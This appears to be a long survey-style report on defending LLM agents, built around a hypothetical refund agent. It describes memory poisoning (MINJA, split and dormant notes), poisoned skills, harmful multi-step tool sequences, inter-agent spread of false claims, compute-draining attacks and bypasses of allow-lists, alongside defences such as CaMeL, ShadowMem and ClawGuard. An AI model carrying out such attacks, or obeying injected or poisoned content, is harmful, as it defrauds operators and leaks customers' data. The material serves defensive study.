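In three tests that placed instructions in web pages, documents and other tool results, no more than about 7% of attacks succeeded, even without a defence. The models resisted this best-known form of injection far better than they resisted poisoned skills. On MCPTox, undefended attacks on them succeeded at a rate close to the average that Wang and colleagues found for other models in 2025.

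ClawGuard closes most of the gap in these tests, but it relies on a user to confirm the list and decide unclear cases. A refund agent that starts whenever an e-mail arrives has no such user. If an employee starts the run instead, the request to work through the day's e-mails is so broad that the list has to include the payment tool, which a poisoned skill could then misuse.

### False cases in a shared memory

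Suppose the refund agent saves its reasoning for each case and looks up the most similar cases when a new e-mail arrives. A customer who can influence the saved reasoning can then influence how the agent treats other customers. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker can't edit the memory directly, and can only send queries and read the replies.

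To attack the refund agent, the attacker would first send an e-mail arguing that returns of a certain kettle now come under another product's rules. The agent repeats the argument in its reasoning and saves the case. The attacker sends more e-mails, each with less of the argument, and the agent fills in the missing part from its saved cases. Eventually an ordinary question about the kettle is enough to produce the false reasoning. When an honest customer writes about the same kettle, the agent finds these cases and follows them.

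Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. The agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries. Later, 76.8% of other users' queries about the target led to the attacker's result. That rate ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient's records for another's to 98.9% when it swapped products on the GPT-4o shopping agent. In the medical and shopping tests, the agents' average performance on unrelated queries fell by less than two points, so a retailer that monitored only overall quality would probably miss the attack.

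These conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory, which started empty or with four records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls the settings largely idealised, and Dong and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. In the test with patient records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but on the shopping agent it stayed above 96%. Another published attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that simply removing duplicates would defeat it.

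The retailer could give each customer a separate memory, so that nobody's e-mails affect anyone else's case. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack another customer's account, but that is much harder than sending an e-mail.

Dong and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a guardrail on incoming queries, with either a prompt that described the attack on the medical agents or a general prompt to flag anything risky.

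| Agent | Attacks flagged, medical prompt | Attacks flagged, general prompt | Harmless queries flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| Medication | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| Shopping | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0% | 32% | 4% |

The medical prompt worked only where its writers already knew what the attack looked like. The general prompt caught fewer than half the attacks on the shopping agent, which is the closest of the four agents to the refund case. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. It adds that agents which save and retrieve information more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

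### Checks on what the agent stores

A guardrail can check each note just before the agent stores it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such checks on ten models, including GPT-5, with 1,227 cases of three kinds:

- **Direct:** a single note contains the harmful claim, for example that kettle refunds no longer need approval.
- **Split:** several notes are harmful only together. One mentions a second returns centre, another says it handles kettles, and a third says that goods sent there count as received on posting.
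- **Dormant:** a note has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as an instruction to copy the monthly refund report to an outside address.

Gao and colleagues counted how often the agent's later answer matched the attacker's aim.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
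| A language model that judges each note | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Ranking notes by the reliability of their source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The combined defence checks notes before storage, filters out unusual ones and ranks the rest by source. None of the defences in the table reduced accuracy on clean tasks by much more than one percentage point. Many injection detectors caused much larger losses on AgentDojo, although the tasks are different.

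Gao and colleagues describe split and dormant notes as structural blind spots for checks before storage, but their figures support only a weaker claim, that the consistency check was less effective against them. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, it prevented 89% of the direct ones, 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones.

Their causal analysis suggests why a check on single notes can disrupt a split attack. They removed notes from the retrieved set and measured how much the answer changed. For two notes, the interaction is

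Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of removing each note alone and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. If the harm needs both notes, removing either one prevents it, so all three effects are equal and Ω equals Δ₁₂. If only one note matters, Ω is zero. In the split cases, removing all the planted notes had an average effect of 0.48, while the average interaction was 0.18. The harm therefore depended partly on the combination, but in many cases one note probably did most of the work, and a check could catch that note.

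A split attack also fails if the agent doesn't retrieve all the pieces. With checks before storage in place, the agent missed at least one piece in 38.6% of the split cases. When it retrieved every piece, the attack led to the harmful result in 83.6% of cases. Ranking by source probably worked better on split attacks than on the others because it only had to push one piece out of the results.

All the cases were fixed in advance, so these rates don't cover adaptive attacks. To catch dormant notes, the retailer could also check each note when the agent retrieves it, because the task that makes the note harmful is known by then.

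### Messages from one agent to another

Suppose the refund agent passes approved cases to a separate payments agent. A customer's e-mail contains a false claim about which account should receive the money. The refund agent accepts the claim and sends the payments agent a short message with the amount and the account number. The message looks routine and contains none of the customer's wording. Because it comes from another of the retailer's agents, a guardrail that scans only outside material will skip it.

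Gao and colleagues tested three routes by which false information can enter an agent's memory: user input, tool results and messages from other agents. Tool results and messages from other agents consistently led to more harmful answers than user input did. The experiment covered only the first agent to receive the false information, so it didn't measure how far the information would spread.

If each affected agent sends the false information to k others, and each of those accepts it and passes it on with probability p, one affected agent leads to an average of k × p more. The spread tends to die out if k × p is below one and can keep growing if it is above one. Gao and colleagues measured harmful answers, not forwarding, so using their overall rates for p is only an illustration. With three recipients and no defence, k × p is 3 × 0.626, or about 1.9. With the consistency check, it falls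 to about 0.6, and an outbreak would affect 2.5 agents on average, including the first. With ten recipients, it is 2.0 even with the check.

An imperfect guardrail can therefore contain the spread in a small group of agents but fail in a larger one. The guardrail has to check internal messages as well as outside text, and the harness has to keep a record of where each claim came from. If the refund agent's message still labelled the account number as the customer's claim, the payments agent or its guardrail could check the number against the account that paid for the kettle.

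### Many refunds below the limit

Checks in all these places still won't catch an attack in which each step is acceptable. Suppose a group of fraudsters has eight customer accounts and makes three claims of $480 on each. They file four claims a night for six nights, saying each time that the goods arrived damaged. The refund agent can pay any amount below $500. The 24 claims total $11,520, but no manager would approve more than $5,000 in refunds to one household.

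| What the check adds up | Highest total | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single refund | $480 | Below $500 | Allows all 24 |
| All refunds to one account | $1,440 | $2,000 | Allows all 24 |
| All refunds in one night, including $3,000 of honest ones | $4,920 | $6,000 | Allows all 24 |
| All refunds to one delivery address | $11,520 if nothing intervenes | $5,000 | Stops the eleventh |

A check on single calls allows all 24 refunds because each is for $480, below the $500 limit. A guardrail that also reads the e-mail finds a plausible complaint about a real order. Even a guardrail that reads everything the agent did in one night has only four of the 24 refunds to examine, mixed in with the honest ones. To recognise the fraud, a check needs records from all six nights and something that connects the eight accounts.

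In this example, the connection is a shared delivery address. The check stops the eleventh refund because it would bring the total for that address to $5,280, but by then the retailer has already paid $4,800. The group could avoid the check by using different addresses. The check could also stop refunds to honest customers who live in the same block of flats, so the retailer might ask a person to review the eleventh claim instead of refusing it.

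A fixed rule adds up refunds more reliably than a language model does. Models may be more useful when the harm depends on the order and purpose of the steps.

### Harmful sequences of ordinary requests

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of that kind. In its main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, delete the original as a duplicate, and then delete all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they delete every copy of the document.

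Li and colleagues used language models to plan 483 such sequences of two to six tool calls, and ran the calls in simulated environments to check that they worked. They then gave each agent a conversation in which the earlier steps had already happened. Another model, playing the user, had up to three turns to get the agent to take the last step. Across eight models, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and the agents refused in 1.2%. The model that judged the results classified fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful.

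The sequence accounts for only part of this success. In 390 of the cases, an attacker model (GPT-4.1 or similar) also requested the last step without the earlier conversation. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method, so the agents took most of the harmful final steps even without the sequence. The attacker also had information about the tools and data in each environment. With real MCP tools and without that information, the full method succeeded in 35.5% of tests on GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5% for an attacker without a prepared sequence. These tests covered only 32 tasks.

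The attacker in these tests is the agent's user, so the tests apply most directly to an employee's stolen account or a chat service that customers use. Li and colleagues leave attacks through e-mails and other outside material to future work.

The steps can also be divided among several agents. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Ahad and colleagues in which a coordinating agent splits a harmful request into tasks that each look harmless. A guardrail on one receiving agent could check only that agent's task.

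Li and colleagues tried several defences that add text to the agent's prompt. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4.1.

| Defence | After one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Summarising the user's overall intention | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits across the conversation | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield, which adds lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

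Asking the model to consider the whole conversation helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared within three turns. ToolShield stayed more effective, perhaps because it had learned from attacks in the same environments. The results come from single runs, and GPT-4.1 was both attacker and judge, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

When Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact text of the defence, its success rate after three turns fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The attacker began to argue openly against the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. A more skilful attacker might make better use of the text.

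### Guardrails that read the whole history

A separate guardrail can also track what an agent has done. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most production guardrails check one call at a time. It also finds that earlier work on multi-step risk lacks a detector that runs alongside the agent and reacts when its steps begin to match a known dangerous sequence. Such a detector could stop an agent from deleting a document's last copy, but only if someone had already listed the sequence of steps that leads to the deletion.

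*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) proposes a guardrail called ShadowMem that doesn't need such a list. One model keeps a running record of facts that matter for security, and a second uses this record to judge the agent's next action. In the housekeeping example, the record might include the fact that the archive now holds the only copy of the document. The paper reports the following attack success rates on sequences from Li and colleagues.

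| Guardrail | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Small judge model without the record | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge without the record | 37.5% |
| Small judge model, trained for the task, without the record | 16.7% |
| ShadowMem, with the record and both parts trained | 8.3% |

Training the judge made the largest difference. The record appears to halve the remaining successes, but all four percentages would fit a test set of 24 attacks, which would mean a drop from four successes to two. Li and colleagues, who call the system MAGE, add that the test replayed fixed sequences. Nobody revised a sequence after ShadowMem blocked it.

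Long histories are hard to judge because the evidence may be sparse, delayed or diluted by harmless material. *TRACE* (2026) therefore trains one component to compress the safety evidence from a history, and another to judge the full history using that compressed evidence. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) uses the history earlier, while the model is still generating its next action. The paper points out that a model can write a refusal and send the forbidden tool call anyway. A guardrail that checked only the refund agent's closing message could then record a refusal even though the refund had gone out.

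These designs can help with a sequence inside one task, where the history contains all the steps and their consequences. They would not detect the 24 refunds unless the retailer also gave them the records of earlier nights and other accounts. A longer history also contains more harmless material and gives the guardrail more to read.

### Forced waste of computation and money

An attacker may try to cost the retailer money by making the agent do unnecessary work. A customer could send the refund agent a complaint that refers to hundreds of old orders. A faulty tool could have a similar effect if it repeatedly returns a message to try again. Each order search is permitted and looks normal, so a guardrail has to track the total steps, tokens and time spent on the case to detect the problem.

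The cost can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the harness sends the accumulated context back to the model each time. If every step adds m tokens, the model processes

m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens over n steps. At 2,000 tokens a step, a case with 10 steps uses 110,000 tokens and a case with 100 steps uses 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the cost rises from $0.22 to $20.20. Five hundred such e-mails would cost the retailer $10,100 and the sender almost nothing. Harnesses that shorten the context or reuse earlier processing pay less, although a hostile MCP server could undo some of the saving by repeatedly changing its tools, which forces reprocessing.

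There are fewer experiments on this kind of attack than on the others. Wang, Gao, Dong, Li and their colleagues all report whether attacks reached their goals, but not what the runs cost. Li and colleagues also limited agents to ten steps after each user message, which is a sensible way to control an experiment's cost but excludes the runaway cases that a retailer would need to know about.

A guardrail that rereads the whole history at each step can make the waste worse, because it processes roughly as many tokens as the agent does. *AgentTrust* notes that a typical session with Anthropic's coding agent exceeds 100,000 tokens, and proposes storing earlier verdicts and checking only what has changed. ShadowMem's compressed record also saves tokens. In the tests with harmful sequences, ShadowMem used 7,000 extra tokens, compared with 12,900 for the trained judge without the record.

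The retailer also has to decide what the harness should do when the guardrail is overloaded or unavailable. If the harness lets tool calls through unchecked, an attacker can flood the guardrail with e-mails and then claim the refunds. *AgentTrust* recommends that guardrails fail safe by blocking calls they cannot check, but then the same flood stops every legitimate refund. The retailer could limit the damage by letting order searches continue and holding only the payments until the guardrail recovers or an employee reviews them.

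## Experiments with designs that restrict the agent

When an attack gets past a guardrail, the agent can still do everything its tools allow. The alternative to better detection is to assume that an e-mail will eventually deceive the refund agent, and to limit what the agent can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. In tests, the strictest designs stop nearly all attempts to add a step to the agent's work, but agents complete fewer tasks. These designs also do little about false claims, such as a customer's lie about a kettle.

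### CaMeL on the refund agent

In 2025, Debenedetti (lead author of AgentDojo) and other researchers published a design called CaMeL, which develops Simon Willison's idea of using two models. One model, the planner, receives only trusted text and decides which tools to use. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. In the refund agent, CaMeL would work as follows.

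1. **Plan.** An employee asks the agent to work through the day's e-mails and refund damaged goods. From this request and the tool descriptions, the planner writes a short program. For each e-mail, the program gets the order number and the reason for the claim, looks up the order, and issues a refund if the reason is damage.
2. **Read.** The program fetches the kettle e-mail and gives it to the reader, which returns an order number and the answer "damaged". The planner never sees the e-mail or these values.
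3. **Track.** The software that runs the program records where each value came from. The order number came from the customer, and the price came from the order database.
4. **Check.** Before the refund call runs, a fixed policy examines the values and their origins. It might require that the price and the receiving account come from the order record, and that the order belongs to the person who sent the e-mail.

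If the e-mail also tells the agent to send a stranger a list of all orders, the reader may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that sends such a list. The customer can still affect which of the planned steps run, because the program pays if the reader returns "damaged" but not if it returns "changed my mind".

The planner can't read the company wiki either, because a wiki page is also a tool result. The retailer would have to put its refund policy in the trusted instructions. That would also stop anyone who edits the wiki from changing the plan.

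### Security and task completion with CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to two to four specialists, such as an e-mail agent and a calendar agent. They ran each model on 949 attacked cases in each setting. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
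|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. Each agent treats its own tool results as untrusted but treats a message from the coordinating agent as a trusted request. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent pasted into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner then added a step that e-mailed the data to an outsider. The retailer would have the same problem if its refund agent included a customer's words in a request to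 a payments agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. It rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, so the receiving planner never sees the customer's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove more generally that protecting each agent separately cannot protect every request in a group of agents that uses an untrusted tool, if the planners can write sufficiently varied programs.

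On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by only another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format so that the planner could write code to handle it. A program written in advance also handles unexpected input badly. If a customer writes "same problem as last time", an ordinary agent can search for the earlier e-mail, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner allowed for this. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they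 work.

On these figures alone, a retailer using GPT-5.5 would lose useful work and gain no security by adopting CaMeL, since none of the attacks succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, however, that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. The best argument for CaMeL is that rewording an e-mail cannot add a step to a program the planner has already finished, whereas an adaptive attacker who tries hundreds of wordings may find one that a detector misses.

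The experiments used no data policies, so they tested the fixed plan but not the final check. They show that CaMeL can keep an e-mail from adding a payment, but not how often it would catch a wrong account number in a payment the plan already includes.

### The limits of tracking data

A fixed plan without a policy can still leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a simple agent whose plan includes sending a reply. The injected text makes the reader copy private notes into the reply, which the agent then sends as planned. A policy can block that reply if the data is labelled. But labels that follow only copied data miss leaks in which a private value decides which step the program takes next. If the refund agent sent one standard reply to customers with a fraud warning on their account and another to everyone else, a customer could learn about the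 warning from which reply they received, even if it contained no text from the record.

Strict tracking, by contrast, blocks legitimate work. In step 3 above, the price comes from the order database, but the program looked up the order using a number the customer supplied. A policy that rejected any value the customer had influenced would therefore block every refund.

The problem is worse in an ordinary agent loop, where the same model reads and plans. *SPA* describes the usual method for such agents, which gives each piece of information a secrecy label and a trustworthiness label. The system combines the labels of everything the model has read into a label for the context, then checks each later call against it. After the refund agent reads its first e-mail, its whole context counts as untrusted, and a strict rule would block all further payments.

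*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let such an agent continue safely. The system checks the labels and the task history before each tool call, then checks the result before the agent reads it. In tests that included simulated business tasks, agents kept between 64.2% and 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for those attacks could still be about 0.2%.

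Labels can also get lost when a model rewrites information. Cai and Wen (2026) show in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted text can influence an agent through a paraphrase, a decision or a note that it reads in a later session. Their tracker, NeuroTaint, looks for all of these and found more such influences than an earlier system called Fides. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it would help the retailer investigate a bad refund more than prevent one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods of live tracking add substantial delay, which makes them less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

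### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one version of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that make an agent more secure by limiting its flexibility. The table shows how they apply to the refund case.

| Pattern | The refund agent under this pattern | What a hostile e-mail can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one action from a short list, such as "send returns form", and never reads the result | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
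| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any e-mail | Change the details of a planned call, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each e-mail and may answer only "damaged" or "not damaged"; a program collects the answers | Falsify the answer about that one e-mail |
| Dual LLM | The planner uses the reader's results without seeing them | Corrupt those results |
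| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the customer's message once the agent has looked up the order | Influence the lookup, but not the reply that follows |

Restricting the reader's answers greatly reduces what an attacker can do. If the reader can return only "damaged" or "not damaged", it cannot pass on an account number or a new instruction. But the agent can then no longer tell a cracked kettle from a missing lid. Reading each e-mail separately also keeps one customer's message from affecting another customer's case.

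An agent restricted to a fixed list of tools can still be made to misuse them. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A planted instruction can still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. For the refund agent, combining "look up an order" with "reply to the customer" can be just as harmful if the content of the e-mail determines which order the agent looks up.

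One of the paper's ten worked examples, a customer service chatbot for a furniture shop, is similar to the refund case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each request to a list of permitted ones, but this also blocks honest requests that nobody at the shop anticipated. They also recommend making customers log in before the chatbot files a return, or limiting each session to one customer's data. They support the examples with arguments and don't measure how much useful work each design would prevent.

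### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some rules restrict only which abilities an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an outsider can use the untrusted content to tell it to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack.

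Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. A refund agent that can pay customers but cannot send messages or open web pages may avoid Willison's trifecta. It still breaks Meta's rule, because it reads customers' e-mails, can access the payment system and can change the retailer's accounts by paying a refund.

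The retailer could comply in three ways.

| What the agent keeps | How it would work | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text and sensitive access | The agent reads e-mails and orders, and an employee approves each refund and reply | Speed |
| Untrusted text and outside action | The agent answers general questions without access to orders or payments | Automatic refunds |
| Sensitive access and outside action | The agent pays refunds based on the warehouse's inspection records and never reads e-mails | Refunds before the goods come back |

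The last version would also make it harder to lie about the kettle, because the retailer would rely on records from warehouse staff, who have seen it, rather than on the customer's claim. This protection would depend on the records being honest and accurate.

An agent may change its combination of abilities during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Memory complicates any rule that applies to a single session. If the refund agent saves a note while reading e-mails and uses it the next day in a session with payment access, the customer's text has entered the second session, so the retailer would have to treat the note as untrusted.

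Meta says that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. Both rules are easy to apply when designing an agent, but they are too coarse to distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one. Most useful business agents also need all three abilities at some point.

### ClawGuard's rules for tool calls

A retailer that cannot remove an ability from its agent can restrict individual tool calls. ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with a list of permitted tools, files and network destinations, and asks the user about unclear calls. It blocks a whole call if any part is forbidden. Some rules, such as a ban on opening stored credentials, apply to every task, and users cannot override them. ClawGuard also removes passwords and keys from tool calls and results.

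Zhao and colleagues compared ClawGuard with MELON and Task Shield, two defences that infer the reason for an action. Task Shield does this by asking a model whether each action serves the user's task. On average across five models, ClawGuard stopped 86.7% of attacks that used poisoned skill files, compared with 69.5% for Task Shield and 60.5% for MELON.

The security tests assumed that the user rejected every unclear call. Agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance on ordinary tasks under that condition, and 95.1% when a user could approve up to three calls per task. The security results don't carry over to the setting with approvals, because a real user might also approve some of the attacks. Most of the performance loss was on web tasks, which involve visiting many different sites. Agents kept only 78.5% of their performance on those tasks without approvals. ClawGuard used about 5% more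 tokens.

ClawGuard enforces its rules in ordinary code, but its results also depend on the model, because the agent's own model writes the rules for each task and judges whether a skill is safe. On suspicious skills from a public collection, the weakest model stopped 11% of attempts to gain extra privileges without ClawGuard and 66% with it, while the best model reached 94% with it. A weak model writes less precise rules, and ClawGuard enforces them even when they are wrong.

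The attacks that still got through on the skill test mostly changed the agent's judgement. One skill contained an instruction to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them. The agent needed no forbidden tool to do this, so there was no call to block. The refund agent could be attacked in the same way, with a skill for damage claims that describes an unsupported claim as sufficient evidence. ClawGuard would then allow the payment, because paying refunds is part of the task.

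### Least privilege and default denial

AWS argues that an organisation should start with fixed controls outside the agent and add classifiers afterwards. It calls the fixed controls a "security box" in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its 2026 advice to the US standards agency NIST. Every interaction between the agent and other systems passes through the box, which limits the tools, operations and data available to the agent.

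The box depends on two older security principles. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices or export the customer list. Default denial, which Cedar's engine applies, means blocking every tool call that no rule permits. If the courier adds a tool that redirects parcels, the agent cannot use it until someone at the retailer writes a rule allowing it.

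Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies that already run agents to prioritise default denial above all else. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they want a policy engine to check what each call affects and what would happen if it went wrong. Low-impact actions can run unattended if the model's confidence is high, but high-impact actions always go to a person. They also recommend automatically suspending an agent when it crosses a set limit.

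AWS and SANS support this advice with reasons and operating experience, but neither compares companies with and without a policy engine. ClawGuard's results give the advice some support, but they also show that someone or something has to write a correct rule for each task. AWS lets customers describe rules in ordinary language, which a model translates into Cedar for a person to review. If nobody reviews the translation carefully, a mistake by the model may end up in a fixed rule.

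### Human approval and approval fatigue

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person. An employee who knows the customer or asks for a photograph can catch a false claim that no policy engine would detect. But people who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% it had reported before. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, according to Willison (2026), while Anthropic's automatic classifier would have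 blocked 89% of those commands.

Anthropic ran the experiment, which supports its own decision to replace most approval requests with the classifier. Paid testers may also worry less about damage than employees who work on their own company's systems. Even so, the gap is large, and Willison accepts that frequent confirmation requests don't keep people safe. He also notes that the classifier would miss 11% of the dangerous commands. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the coding agent goes back to asking the user, and many people would approve a dangerous command.

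The testers were reviewing a stream of routine requests, so the result may not apply to an employee who sees a few unusual refunds a day. If the retailer gets 200 claims a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take almost seven hours. If only 20 claims exceed $200, reviewing those would take 40 minutes and leave time to look at the photographs. Dishonest customers would then have a reason to claim $190, so the retailer would also need a limit on total refunds.

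AWS likewise recommends reserving approval for actions with serious consequences. It suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the agent's record on small kettle refunds is good, the retailer can review those after payment and keep requiring approval before other refunds. This works only if reviewers checked the agent's work, because automatic approvals would also make the agent look reliable.

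The approval screen also has to show the right information. An employee who sees only "Refund $80 for order 4127?" can't tell that the account number came from the customer's e-mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking the origin of data could help people make such decisions. They also warn that an attacker can use invisible characters to hide private data in a message, so even a careful reviewer might approve the message.

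### What a restricted agent can still get wrong

A false-fact attack passes through all these designs unless the retailer checks the fact. With CaMeL, a customer who falsely claims that a kettle is damaged can get an $80 refund even though every component works correctly. The planner includes a refund for damaged goods, the reader reports that the customer claims damage, and the policy engine approves the $80.

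Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. CaMeL would allow all 24 of the $480 refunds in the earlier example, because each is part of a legitimate plan.

Fixed controls have already failed because their policies were badly written, even though the controls enforced those policies correctly. Willison describes how Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted network traffic to an approved list of sites. The list included Anthropic's own service, and researchers found that an attacker could use an account there to receive stolen files. Similarly, Salesforce's list of trusted sites included an address whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it and received customer data. *SPA* notes more generally that detailed policies protect an agent only if each tool's policy is correct and complete.

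A compromised tool can defeat the restrictions. CaMeL's planner treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description can influence the plan before the agent reads any e-mail. A malicious tool can also accept a permitted call and then do something else. If the courier's tracking service copies customers' addresses to a stranger, the policy engine detects only a valid request to track a parcel. The retailer can limit the loss by sending the courier a parcel number without the customer's name.

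### Restrictions in mainstream products

By autumn 2026, some large suppliers had adopted the simpler restrictions. In June, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which is available to free and paid personal accounts and some business accounts. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison approves because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI says injected text can still make an answer wrong. The mode is off by default, and OpenAI's security chief describes it as a choice for people at higher risk who can accept fewer functions.

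Anthropic restricts the web addresses that its Claude chatbot can open, to stop injected text from making it put private data into a new address. In July, a researcher got around this rule by leading the chatbot through a series of prepared links, and Anthropic then tightened the rule. AWS sells Cedar policies as part of its platform for agents, so customers can deny actions by default without writing their own policy engine.

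Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Code, making its classifier the default for most individual and team plans in August. Enterprise administrators can choose to do the same. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models with the classifier on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of the classifier could recognise a malicious software package when a project's normal instructions include installing it.

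These products limit individual actions or ways of sending data, and none of the restrictions described here separates planning from reading as CaMeL does. One reason may be the engineering work, since a planner needs a precise description of every tool's output and general-purpose products let customers add new tools at any time. Even sandboxes, which are simpler, need configuring for each new capability, as Anthropic acknowledges.

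### Restrictions for each kind of application

An organisation's choices follow from what it controls, so the strictest designs are mainly available for agents it builds itself.

| Restriction | First-party agent | Second-party agent | Third-party chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planner and reader | Engineers can build it into the harness | Only if the supplier offers it | Only the supplier can add it |
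| Tracking the origin of data | Engineers can label each source and write policies for each tool | Only if the platform keeps the labels | Only the supplier can add it |
| Default denial of tool calls | A policy engine in front of every tool | The platform's policies, and a policy engine in front of the organisation's own systems | Administrators can block connectors where the service allows it |
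| Removing one of the three abilities | Engineers can remove any of them | The service manager can leave out a connector or a trigger | Staff can leave company accounts unconnected or use a restricted mode |
| Human approval | Before any call, with whatever details the reviewer needs | Where the platform offers it, or in the organisation's own systems | The service's own requests for approval; staff carry out unconnected actions themselves |

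Willison thinks the only safe way to use third-party chatbots is to avoid the lethal trifecta. Design patterns don't help people who combine tools in software they can't change, and suppliers can't foresee every combination. The retailer's most useful decision may therefore be to deny public chatbots access to the company mailbox.

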